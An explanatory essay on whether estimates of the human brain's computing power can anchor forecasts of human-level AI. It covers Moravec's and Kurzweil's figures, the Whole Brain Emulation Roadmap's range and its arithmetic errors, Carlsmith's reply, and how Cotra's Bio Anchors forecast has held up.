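# Can the brain's computing power anchor AI forecasts? The range in the Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap and Carlsmith's reply

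## Forecasts that rest on one figure for the brain's computing power

A brain-compute anchor is an estimate of the human brain's computing power that a forecaster uses as a starting point for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made such forecasts famous in the 1990s. Each settled on one figure for the brain, extrapolated the falling price of computing, and looked for the year when an affordable machine would reach that figure.

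The objection to these forecasts is that nobody knows the figure. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford University, estimated that running a faithful software copy of a brain would take anywhere from about 1e18 to 1e25 operations per second (1e18 is a 1 followed by 18 zeros), depending on how much biological detail the copy has to include. They were planning brain emulation rather than predicting when AI would arrive, and in AI they saw no "clear metric of how far we are from success". But their range is a problem for any forecast that relies on a single number. The main reply comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks rather than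 to copy its workings, and thought 1e15 operations per second was more likely than not to be enough.

### Operations, neurons and spikes

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine can do in a second. Moravec uses MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and Kurzweil uses "calculations per second". The units don't match exactly. An instruction may only move a number from one place to another, and some instructions take several times as long as others, as a programmer points out in *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of Kurzweil's latest book. These forecasts deal in orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten, so a mismatch of two or three times makes little difference. FLOP/s also leaves out memory and the speed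 at which a machine can move data, which matters more. Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough of both, and warns that his figures alone aren't enough to determine which actual computers could match a brain.

The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons (the best count is about 86 billion), cells that signal to one another. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down its long output fibre. The fibre's branches meet other cells at junctions called synapses, where the spike can release chemicals that push the next cell's voltage up or down. Modellers often represent the size of that push with one number. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. Many estimates of the brain's computing power start with the number of times per second that a spike reaches a synapse anywhere in the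 brain, calculated by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses on each and by the firing rate.

### From a brain figure to a date

The forecasting argument has four steps.

1. Estimate the FLOP/s of a human brain.
2. Extrapolate the price of computing, to find how many FLOP/s a given sum will buy in each future year.
3. Read off the year in which a computer at a chosen price reaches the brain's figure. This is brain parity.
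4. Infer that AI will match people in or near that year.

These forecasts depend a good deal on the hardware price chosen. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998) estimated that the biggest supercomputers of the day were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec saw no reason to use one to imitate a single person when there were already plenty of people. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, so he tracked the computing power available at that price.

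The same steps work with other units and prices. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, the forecasting research group AI Impacts used a benchmark of how fast a computer can pass messages through a network. It estimated the brain's performance at between one and thirty times the record of Sequoia, then the leading supercomputer on the test, and priced that much hardware at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. If prices fall tenfold every four years, the cost drops to $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years. The group wrote that human-level AI should then be replacing well-paid workers if hardware on that scale were enough to produce it, which is the assumption in step 4.

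Moravec had a historical argument for step 4. By his account, the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because researchers used advances in hardware to get cheaper machines rather than faster ones, and AI stalled. After 1990 the power doubled every year, and programs that read text, recognised speech and steered cars across country began to work. This is decent evidence that too little hardware holds AI back, but weaker evidence that AI will advance once there is enough.

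### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, a part of the brain whose work engineers already knew how to do with computers. This thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye detects edges and movement in the image and sends the results down the optic nerve. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying signals about its own patch of the image some ten times a second, for a total of 10 million detections a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each comparable detection, so a computer needs to run 1e9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match the retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate for the brain is 100 million MIPS, or 1e14 instructions per second.

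Most of the risk of error is in the last multiplication. Moravec scaled by volume, but he could have scaled by number of neurons. His article gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would have lowered his answer to 1e12. His estimate had also changed over the years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got about 1e12. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled the retina comparison by neuron count and got 1e13. He later switched to volume, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 1e14.

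Moravec also checked his figure against chess. When Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess, it did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the near-even match as support. But he had no separate measurement of the share Kasparov used. A tenth or a thousandth would have been hard to rule out, and either would have implied a different figure for the brain's computing power.

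Moravec used the figure of 1e14 instructions per second to predict that home computers would have the brain's computing power before 2030. He expected human-level intelligence to take longer. He pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected rising computer power to flood the peaks within about half a century. In his magazine article *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots running at 1e14 instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. So even on his forecasts, "near that year" in step 4 could mean twenty years later.

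### Kurzweil's estimate from connections

Kurzweil's calculation in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) needs no retina. Take 1e11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, and let every connection perform 200 calculations per second:

1e11 × 1,000 × 200 = 2e16 calculations per second.

The 200 corresponds to a neuron that needs five milliseconds to reset between spikes, which is how Kurzweil explained a similar calculation in 2005. This is a maximum rate, so using it for every connection means assuming that the whole brain fires at that rate all the time. In Edge's *The Singularity*, a talk from soon after the book, Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing to match this figure in about twenty years, but acknowledged that whether the software would exist was "more controversial".

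In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used other estimates besides the one Moravec based on the retina. Software by the hearing researcher Lloyd Watts locates sounds as well as people do. It needs about 1e11 calculations per second to replace brain regions with at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, which scales up to about 1e14 for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, scaled up to 1e15. Kurzweil took the agreement among these estimates as a sign that they were roughly right and adopted 1e16 to be safe. But each estimate starts from a part of the brain that somebody had already imitated and assumes that the rest needs about as much computing power per neuron or per gram, so their agreement can't test that assumption.

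Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy hardware matching the brain's computing power by around 2020 and allowed roughly another decade for the software. That fits his prediction, first made in 1999, that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029 by conversing in text so well that nobody could tell it from a person. His better-known date of 2045 is for what he calls the Singularity, not for matching the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs that date as an extrapolation of hardware combined with a guess about how much machine computation would transform society.

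### Performing and copying, already in 2005

Kurzweil's 2005 book also gives a much higher figure, for "uploading" a particular person with their memories and character. His working figure of 1e16 calculations per second is for doing what the brain's regions do, such as recognising patterns, reasoning and responding to emotion. He thought uploading might require a computer to simulate individual neurons and their parts. He started from about 1e16 synaptic events per second and allowed 1,000 calculations for each, to capture the complicated ways signals combine inside a neuron. The result is 1e19 calculations per second, a thousand times his working figure and inside Sandberg and Bostrom's range.

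In 1998, Moravec had already made much the same distinction as Carlsmith, between simulating neurons and reproducing what they do. His total allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time. A critic who argues against Moravec or Kurzweil by citing the computing power needed to copy a brain therefore has to show that the brain's functions can't be reproduced with the smaller amount they estimated.

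### How the dates have held up

Moravec's hardware date has held up. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, supplied about 1e14 FLOP/s for some $10,000 in 2020. In June 2024 Kurzweil told a radio interviewer, in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), that a dollar now bought 135 billion calculations per second, which puts the price of 1e14 at about $740. His summary of his new book, in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, gives half a trillion per dollar, or $200 for the same power. In both places he quotes a 75-quadrillion-fold improvement since 1939, which fits only the half-trillion figure. The newest points on his price chart are Google chips that customers can rent but not buy, as *Will our children become cyborgs?* notes, so a purchase price for them is partly guesswork. Even with a generous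 allowance for that, Moravec's "before 2030" looks safe. Moravec's date of 2050 for robots that rival people is still open.

Kurzweil's date for $1,000 of hardware to match the brain was too early by his original figure of 2e16 calculations per second. By his own prices, $1,000 in 2024 bought between 1.35e14 and 5e14 calculations per second, and 2e16 is 40 to 150 times more than that. His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, gives a doubling time of about sixteen months for computing power per dollar. At that pace, $1,000 will buy 2e16 in the early 2030s, more than ten years late, and the gap is still wide in December 2026. His supercomputer forecast was more accurate. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to pass 1e16 early in the next decade, and Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached 1.76e16 in 2012.

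He has since lowered the figure from 1e16 in 2005 to 1e14 in his 2024 book, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?*. In the Science Friday interview he said he had assumed "about a trillion", or 1e12, though he seems to have been speaking loosely. With 1e14, $1,000 of computing matches the brain in the early 2020s, close to the old schedule.

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI stayed at 2029 when his figure for the brain fell from 2e16 to 1e14, although a 200-fold cut is worth about ten years at a sixteen-month doubling time. His prediction therefore doesn't depend on the exact brain figure. It may well turn out right. Kurzweil recalls that experts at a Stanford conference expected a wait of a hundred years on average, but by June 2024 he was saying that most people expected human-level AI sooner than he did. As of December 2026, 2029 no longer looks like an extreme forecast.

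### Objections that would survive an exact figure

Two objections to these forecasts are often confused with doubts about the brain figure, but they would apply even if neuroscientists agreed on it. One is that hardware is useless without the right software, which Moravec and Kurzweil both accepted and answered with separate arguments. The other is that running an AI system takes far less computation than training it, so a computer powerful enough to run a brain-sized system may be far too weak to train one.

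Training a system means creating it by giving it examples and adjusting its internal numbers. This takes far more computation than using the finished system once, because training involves running it an enormous number of times. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, which takes about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times more. Moravec had allowed for some of this in 1998. He expected factory machines, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, to do the learning once and copy the results into every robot. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report, also for Open Philanthropy, later based its whole forecast on the computation needed for training.

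Doubt about the figure itself is harder to answer because the neuroscience is so incomplete. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Without a working model of even such a small nervous system, researchers have little evidence about which details of a human brain a computer can leave out.

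## The objection: the roadmap gives a range, not a number

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the roadmap after a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed how to copy a human brain into software. The plan was to scan one brain in fine detail and build a model that would behave in essentially the same way. The builders would need a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. The model should then reproduce the brain's behaviour, even if nobody understood how the brain produces thought.

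A team following this plan has to decide how small the parts should be, so Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at several levels of detail.

### The cost of each level

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of emulation, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. They give no processing estimate for the first two, which treat the brain as a set of large modules, or for the last, which covers quantum interactions between molecules. From level 4 on, each level keeps the contents of the one before and adds finer detail.

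The dates in the table are the earliest years when somebody could afford to run the emulation as fast as a living brain. One column assumes the processing power a dollar buys in ordinary computers grows tenfold every 6.4 years. The other uses a supercomputer trend of tenfold growth every 3.7 years.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Date, ordinary computers | Date, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
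| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 1e15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of each synapse | 1e18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small sections of each neuron | 1e22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1e25 | 2087 | 2044 |
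| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes | 1e26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | The forms that groups of joined proteins take | 1e27 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those groups sit inside the cell | 1e30 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and movement of every molecule | 1e43 | 2201 | 2111 |

Each processing figure is meant to be a product of three numbers:

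FLOP/s = entities × FLOP per entity at each time-step × time-steps per second.

For the metabolome, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the brain's neurons into 1e16 compartments, sections small enough to treat as uniform. They track 100 substances in each, or 1e18 quantities in total. They allow 1,000 FLOP for each update. They assume 10,000 updates a second because ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, open in about a tenth of a millisecond. This gives 1e18 × 1e3 × 1e4 = 1e25 FLOP/s.

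The spiking network has 1e15 connections, each needing 10 FLOP per step, at 1,000 steps a second. Moving to the metabolome multiplies the number of entities by 1,000, the FLOP per entity at each step by 100, and the steps per second by 10. Together these increases amount to six orders of magnitude, but the two figures in the table differ by seven.

### Mistakes in the figures

The missing factor of ten comes from an error in the row for the spiking network. The row gives 1e18, but its inputs multiply to 1e19. Carlsmith points out in an endnote that the 1e18 figure doesn't fit the method used in the rest of the table.

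There is a larger discrepancy between the electrophysiology row and an appendix to the same report. In the appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computation needed to simulate a brain of 1e11 neurons with 10,000 compartments each. Every compartment runs the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a standard description of how ion channels produce a spike. They allow 1,200 FLOP per compartment and get 1.2e18 FLOP/s, nearly four orders of magnitude below the 1e22 in the main table. But the 1,200 comes from a list of neuron models by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which they reproduce elsewhere, and in that list it is the number of FLOP needed to simulate one millisecond. They appear to have used it for a full second. Correcting this multiplies the estimate by 1,000, giving 1.2e21 FLOP/s, which is within a factor of ten of the main table.

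The column heading for the supercomputer dates gives a budget of $1 million, but the dates fit a budget of $100 million. The price formula in the appendix starts from Roadrunner, a machine that reached about 1e15 FLOP/s in 2008 for roughly $100 million. By that formula, $1 million would buy the 1e18 FLOP/s for a spiking network in 2026 rather than 2019, and the dates for levels 5 and 6 would be 2041 and 2052. The dates for ordinary computers do fit $1 million, so the gap between the two columns looks about seven years wider than it should.

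The estimates still have some use, and the figure of 1e18 for a spiking network has some outside support. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain and 1e15 randomly arranged connections. His 27 processors, each running at 3 billion cycles a second, took about fifty days (4.2 million seconds) to simulate one second of brain activity. That is 3.4e17 processor cycles per simulated second. A cycle isn't exactly a FLOP, but the result is close enough to suggest that 1e18 is a reasonable figure for a simple spiking model.

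The computing power needed at a given level of detail also depends on the modeller's choices. Izhikevich designed a simplified neuron that takes 13 FLOP per millisecond and, by his count, can reproduce 21 features of real neurons' firing. The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1,200 and reproduces 19. Sandberg and Bostrom thought such shortcuts might reduce the computation by two orders of magnitude, provided that the chemistry and electricity inside a neuron don't affect the network in ways the simpler model misses. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for large brain simulations, that a very detailed simulation would take 1e18 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for the electrophysiology level is 10,000 times higher.

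### The poll behind the range

The full table covers 28 orders of magnitude. The narrower range of 1e18 to 1e25 comes from an informal poll at the workshop about the level of detail that emulation would require. The consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9, where the computing requirement reaches 1e30 FLOP/s. Fiala expected level 4 to be the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain. He thought that capturing all the effects of ion channels and chemical signals would probably take level 6 or finer.

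This is thin evidence for such an important range. Sandberg and Bostrom name thirteen participants, including the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord, but give no vote count. Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended. People who travel to a workshop on brain emulation presumably tend to think it feasible, which may favour levels of emulation that need less computing power. The range reflects what a small, interested group believed in 2007, and the true requirement could lie outside it.

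### The argument against a single date

Used against forecasts of brain parity, the range supports this argument:

1. A date for brain parity requires a figure for the brain's FLOP/s.
2. That figure depends on the level of detail at which a computer has to reproduce the brain.
3. Neuroscientists haven't established which level is enough, and informed people disagree over levels 4 to 6 at least.
4. The costs of those levels differ by seven orders of magnitude, which hardware takes decades to cover.
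5. Therefore nobody is justified in giving a single date for brain parity.

On the supercomputer trend, computers reach parity with the brain in 2019 at the bottom of the range and in 2044 at the top, a gap of 25 years. On the slower trend for ordinary computers, the dates are 2042 and 2087, a gap of 45 years. Correcting the spiking-network figure to 1e19 narrows the range to six orders of magnitude and the gaps to about 22 and 38 years. These gaps are still large, so the argument holds despite the arithmetic mistakes.

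Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures, 1e14 and 2e16, also lie below the whole range, which is awkward for them. In their appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom assign Moravec's estimate to level 3 and Kurzweil's to level 4. A critic can say that each forecaster chose a level without defending the choice, and that most of the workshop would have thought Moravec's level too coarse for emulation. But the second premise may not hold for AI. Carlsmith's estimate is for a computer that does the brain's tasks, and such a computer might not have to reproduce the brain's workings at any of these levels.

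The numbered argument is a reconstruction; Sandberg and Bostrom did not make it. Bostrom himself published a single figure, 1e17 operations per second, in 1998. Sandberg criticised Moravec's estimate that year, in comments that Carlsmith quotes, but for a different reason. He thought the retina was so specialised and regular that scaling up from it could bias the result.

Readers can easily pick the wrong dates from the roadmap. A draft discussed on an online forum reported that computers would have the capacity to emulate a brain as a spiking network by 2019, or with its neurotransmitters and other small molecules by 2029. A commenter pointed out that 2029 was the roadmap's date for sufficient memory, and that its date for sufficient processing power was 2044. The commenter used the range to correct a forecast, but the draft's writer wasn't defending a single figure for the brain, so the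 exchange illustrates only part of the objection.

### Forecasting without choosing a level

Sandberg and Bostrom called their estimates "quite debatable" but thought they could still give useful dates without exact numbers, since an extra order of magnitude adds only about five years. That is a fair answer to the mistake in the spiking-network row but a poor one to the choice between levels 4 and 6, which differ by seven orders of magnitude, or about 35 years.

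The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap mainly concludes that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if electrophysiological models are enough. That timing also depends on the faster hardware trend. For ordinary computers, the Roadmap's table gives a date of 2068.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, dealt with the problem more directly. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs and counts how often each result occurs. In each of 100,000 scenarios, Sandberg's program drew a level of detail and used the roadmap's method to calculate the computing needed. The average level was towards the detailed end of electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level. The program also drew a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future path for computer prices that eventually levels off, and dates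 by which scanning technology and neuroscience would be ready. Emulation arrived once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all in place.

Of the scenarios in which emulation arrived at all, half reached it before 2064. The middle half fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 percent came before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56 percent of cases and neuroscience in 35 percent, so in many cases a more exact figure for the brain's computing power wouldn't have changed the date. In a fifth of all scenarios, hardware never became good enough. When Sandberg substituted another history of computer prices, the median came only five years earlier, in 2059, but the share of scenarios in which hardware never became good enough rose to 51 percent.

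This is a better way to forecast than picking one row of the table. A forecaster who doesn't know the level can still give a probability for each decade, and the argument against a single date doesn't apply to those probabilities. But they are only as reliable as their inputs. Sandberg took the average level from the workshop's consensus, so the poll's weakness affects his results too, and he described the inputs as his own guesses. His dates are also for brain emulation, not for AI that matches people by other means.

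### Why the level is still unknown

The right level of detail depends on whether the brain has scale separation. A system has this property when a simpler summary can capture how its small-scale details affect the larger system. Computers have it, so software that imitates an old computer can track the bits in its memory and the rules for changing them, and ignore the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids don't have it, so predicting the large-scale flow means simulating the small scale as well.

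In the brain, the cut-off might be at the synapse, where a few numbers describing a signal's strength could replace the chemistry that produces it. It might instead be at a finer scale, where concentrations could replace individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that whole brain emulation isn't feasible without such a cut-off.

There was evidence both for and against needing a very detailed model. Experimenters can influence an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing the strength of synapses, but many of these may do the same few jobs, in which case a much simpler model would be enough. The brain also tolerates a lot of random noise, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise might behave as the original brain could have. Sandberg and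 Bostrom proposed to settle the question by emulating small parts of nervous systems at several levels of detail and comparing the results.

Researchers still haven't settled which biological details a faithful emulation needs, which Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe as a central question in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They are unsure about specific proteins, direct electrical connections between neurons, and the brain's non-neuronal cells, among other things. But models of *C. elegans* now reproduce specific behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce the known activity of some circuits. Research groups have also used large clusters of graphics processors to simulate networks approaching the size of the human brain. Those simulations use simplified neurons, so they are evidence that computers can handle a network of that size, but not that the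 simplifications are harmless.

Zanichelli and colleagues also found that memory and the speed of communication between processors have replaced raw processing power as the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains. This could weaken the objection, because the levels differ far less in memory than in processing power. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, a spiking network (level 4) needs 8,000 terabytes, electrophysiology (level 5) 10,000 and the metabolome (level 6) 1 million. From level 4 to level 6, memory rises 125-fold while processing rises ten-million-fold, and the dates for enough memory run only from 2019 to 2029. But a metabolome model would do vastly more arithmetic on each stored number than today's simplified simulations do, so processing power could easily become the main limit again.

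Zanichelli and colleagues recommend studying roundworms, young zebrafish and fruit flies first to find out which details matter. Researchers would record an animal's neural activity, then map the same animal's wiring and molecules, and test how much a model can leave out before it stops matching the recordings. Such combined data are still extremely rare. As of the 2025 report, nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once precisely enough to pick out single spikes.

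## How much the brain figure changes a forecast

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report (2020) used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For the brain, Cotra used a probability distribution centred on 1e15 FLOP/s, following Carlsmith's work, with a spread of a few orders of magnitude either way. She moved the centre up to 1e16 FLOP/s for an AI model because she expected it to be less efficient than a brain.

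### From running a brain to training one

A figure in FLOP/s gives the cost of running a model, and Cotra needed the total cost of training one. She calculated it as

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds of training.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that amount of data is three or four words. The number of subjective seconds training takes depends on how many examples the model needs, which rises with its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). It also depends on the "effective horizon length", which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. If a model is learning to answer true-or-false questions about a sentence, the horizon may be as short as the sentence. A model learning to plan a research project might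 need months of experience to get one useful piece of feedback.

Cotra didn't know which biological process was the right comparison for training, so she used six and weighted each. The research group Epoch AI lists her medians, which all assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
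| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 1,000 subjective seconds | 1e32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain's FLOP/s, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 1e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 1e3 to 1e6 seconds | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 1e6 to 1e9 seconds | 1e37 | 20% |
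| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The last 10 percent covers the chance that all six are too low. Cotra combined these requirements with forecasts of chip prices, spending and better algorithms. This gave an 8 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

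### What the distribution settles

Cotra's distribution, like Sandberg's Monte Carlo model, avoids the argument against a single date, but someone still has to choose the distribution. Anyone who thinks AI must copy the brain's mechanisms would move its centre from 1e15 to between 1e18 and 1e25, three to ten orders of magnitude higher. That would affect 80 percent of Cotra's weight, everything except the evolution anchor and the reserve. The choice of centre therefore still depends on the disputed brain figure, and Cotra's choice is sound only if AI can do the brain's tasks without copying its mechanisms.

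An exact figure for the brain's computing power would also not remove most of the spread in the forecast. The horizon length alone can vary by nine orders of magnitude, more than the seven in the roadmap's range, and Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty.

Even the simplest anchor, the lifetime anchor, depends on judgement. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for 32 years performs about 1e24 FLOP, but Cotra's median for this anchor is ten thousand times higher. Epoch AI puts the unadjusted figure at 1e27 and gives two of Cotra's reasons for choosing a higher one. One is that engineered systems are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. The other is that a low figure would have implied a substantial chance that a model on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for playing StarCraft, would transform the world.

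### What an order of magnitude costs in years

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If it grows by a constant factor each year, then

delay in years = orders of magnitude ÷ log10(yearly growth factor).

Cotra and Tom Davidson, who later extended her model, assumed growth of roughly 3.6-fold a year. Later measurements put it at 10.7-fold.

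| Yearly growth | One order of magnitude | Seven orders | Seven orders, if data needs rise with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 12.6 years | 25 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.0 year | 6.8 years | 13.6 years |

If training compute is proportional to the brain's FLOP/s, as in the middle columns, a tenfold higher brain figure means ten times the training compute. But a bigger model usually needs more data too. If the data grows in proportion to model size, a tenfold bigger model takes a hundred times the compute and every delay doubles, as in the last column.

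Even the doubled delay at the measured rate is much shorter than the 25 to 45 years that the same range implied under the roadmap's price trends. The roadmap counted only falling hardware prices, but effective compute also grows when companies spend more and find better algorithms.

All of this depends on growth continuing, and Cotra expected it to slow. She projected that after 2025 computing prices would halve every two and a half years, spending would double every two years, and algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. Together these amount to about 2.5-fold growth a year, so seven orders of magnitude would take about 18 years. She also capped spending on a training run at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP and assumed that prices would stop falling after six orders of magnitude. A forecaster who expects growth to reach such limits soon has good reason to care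 about the brain figure.

Recent evidence points to faster growth. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling the measured rate would cut the time needed to cover seven orders of magnitude to 3.4 years. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027.

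Other measures are harder to interpret. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later stages of training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But measured progress in what the models can do hasn't sped up to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

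A single growth factor is also a simplification. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new algorithms help more in larger training runs. In his made-up example, one design saves 10 percent in a run of 1e20 FLOP and makes a run of 1e25 FLOP four times as efficient. The measured gain from algorithms therefore depends on the size of the run.

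### Why Bio Anchors was late

The forecast of the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. Scott Alexander reviewed it in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and attributed the error mainly to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Davidson's 2023 version accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions of both models with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, and made a smaller mistake by ignoring the growing length of training runs. But they expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200 percent. With the measured growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030.

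Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that a 2019 program could match AlexNet, a program from 2012, with 44 times less computation, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, since researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Even without that adjustment, the study implied gains of only about 70 percent a year. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on the rate of algorithmic progress than on any of her other three main inputs.

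The mistake about growth moved the forecast by roughly ten years. Alexander describes the distance from the models of 2020 to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take until about 2042 at 3.6-fold annual growth and until about 2032 at 10.7-fold. At the slower rate, Cotra's brain figure alone would have had to be wrong by five and a half orders of magnitude to move the date as much.

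Ajeya Cotra used probability distributions where they were less useful. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised her model for treating falling prices and algorithmic progress as fixed values, which made it overconfident. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

The recalculated date of 2030 only weakly supports the anchors. Human-level AI hasn't arrived yet, so Alexander could compare 2030 only with current expectations. At 10.7-fold annual growth, a thousandfold error in the anchors moves the date by about three years. Dates of 2027 and 2033 would both have seemed reasonable in early 2026, so anchors that were a thousand times too low or too high would also have produced a plausible date.

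### The objection that the brain figure would not help

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected brain-based forecasts altogether in 2021. He argued that we can't infer what resources AI will need from what the brain uses, because the two use them so differently. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with that much power.

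The roadmap objection is that nobody knows the brain's FLOP/s, which neuroscientists could in principle fix. Yudkowsky's objection would stand even if they measured the figure exactly, because he expected new methods to change how much computation AI needs in a way that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which engineers could build in 1920 but not in 1900.

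Alexander says that no such break has come and that AI has improved much as Cotra expected, through larger training runs and measurable gains in efficiency. But he concedes that Yudkowsky was right about the date. Yudkowsky had reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner, but existing methods turned out to be quick enough.

One defender of Yudkowsky replied that the break did come, around 2024, when developers began having models use much more computation on each problem before answering. Alexander counts this as a kink in the trend but thinks it is too small to explain why the forecast's date was too late. He seems right, given how far the measured growth rates alone move the date.

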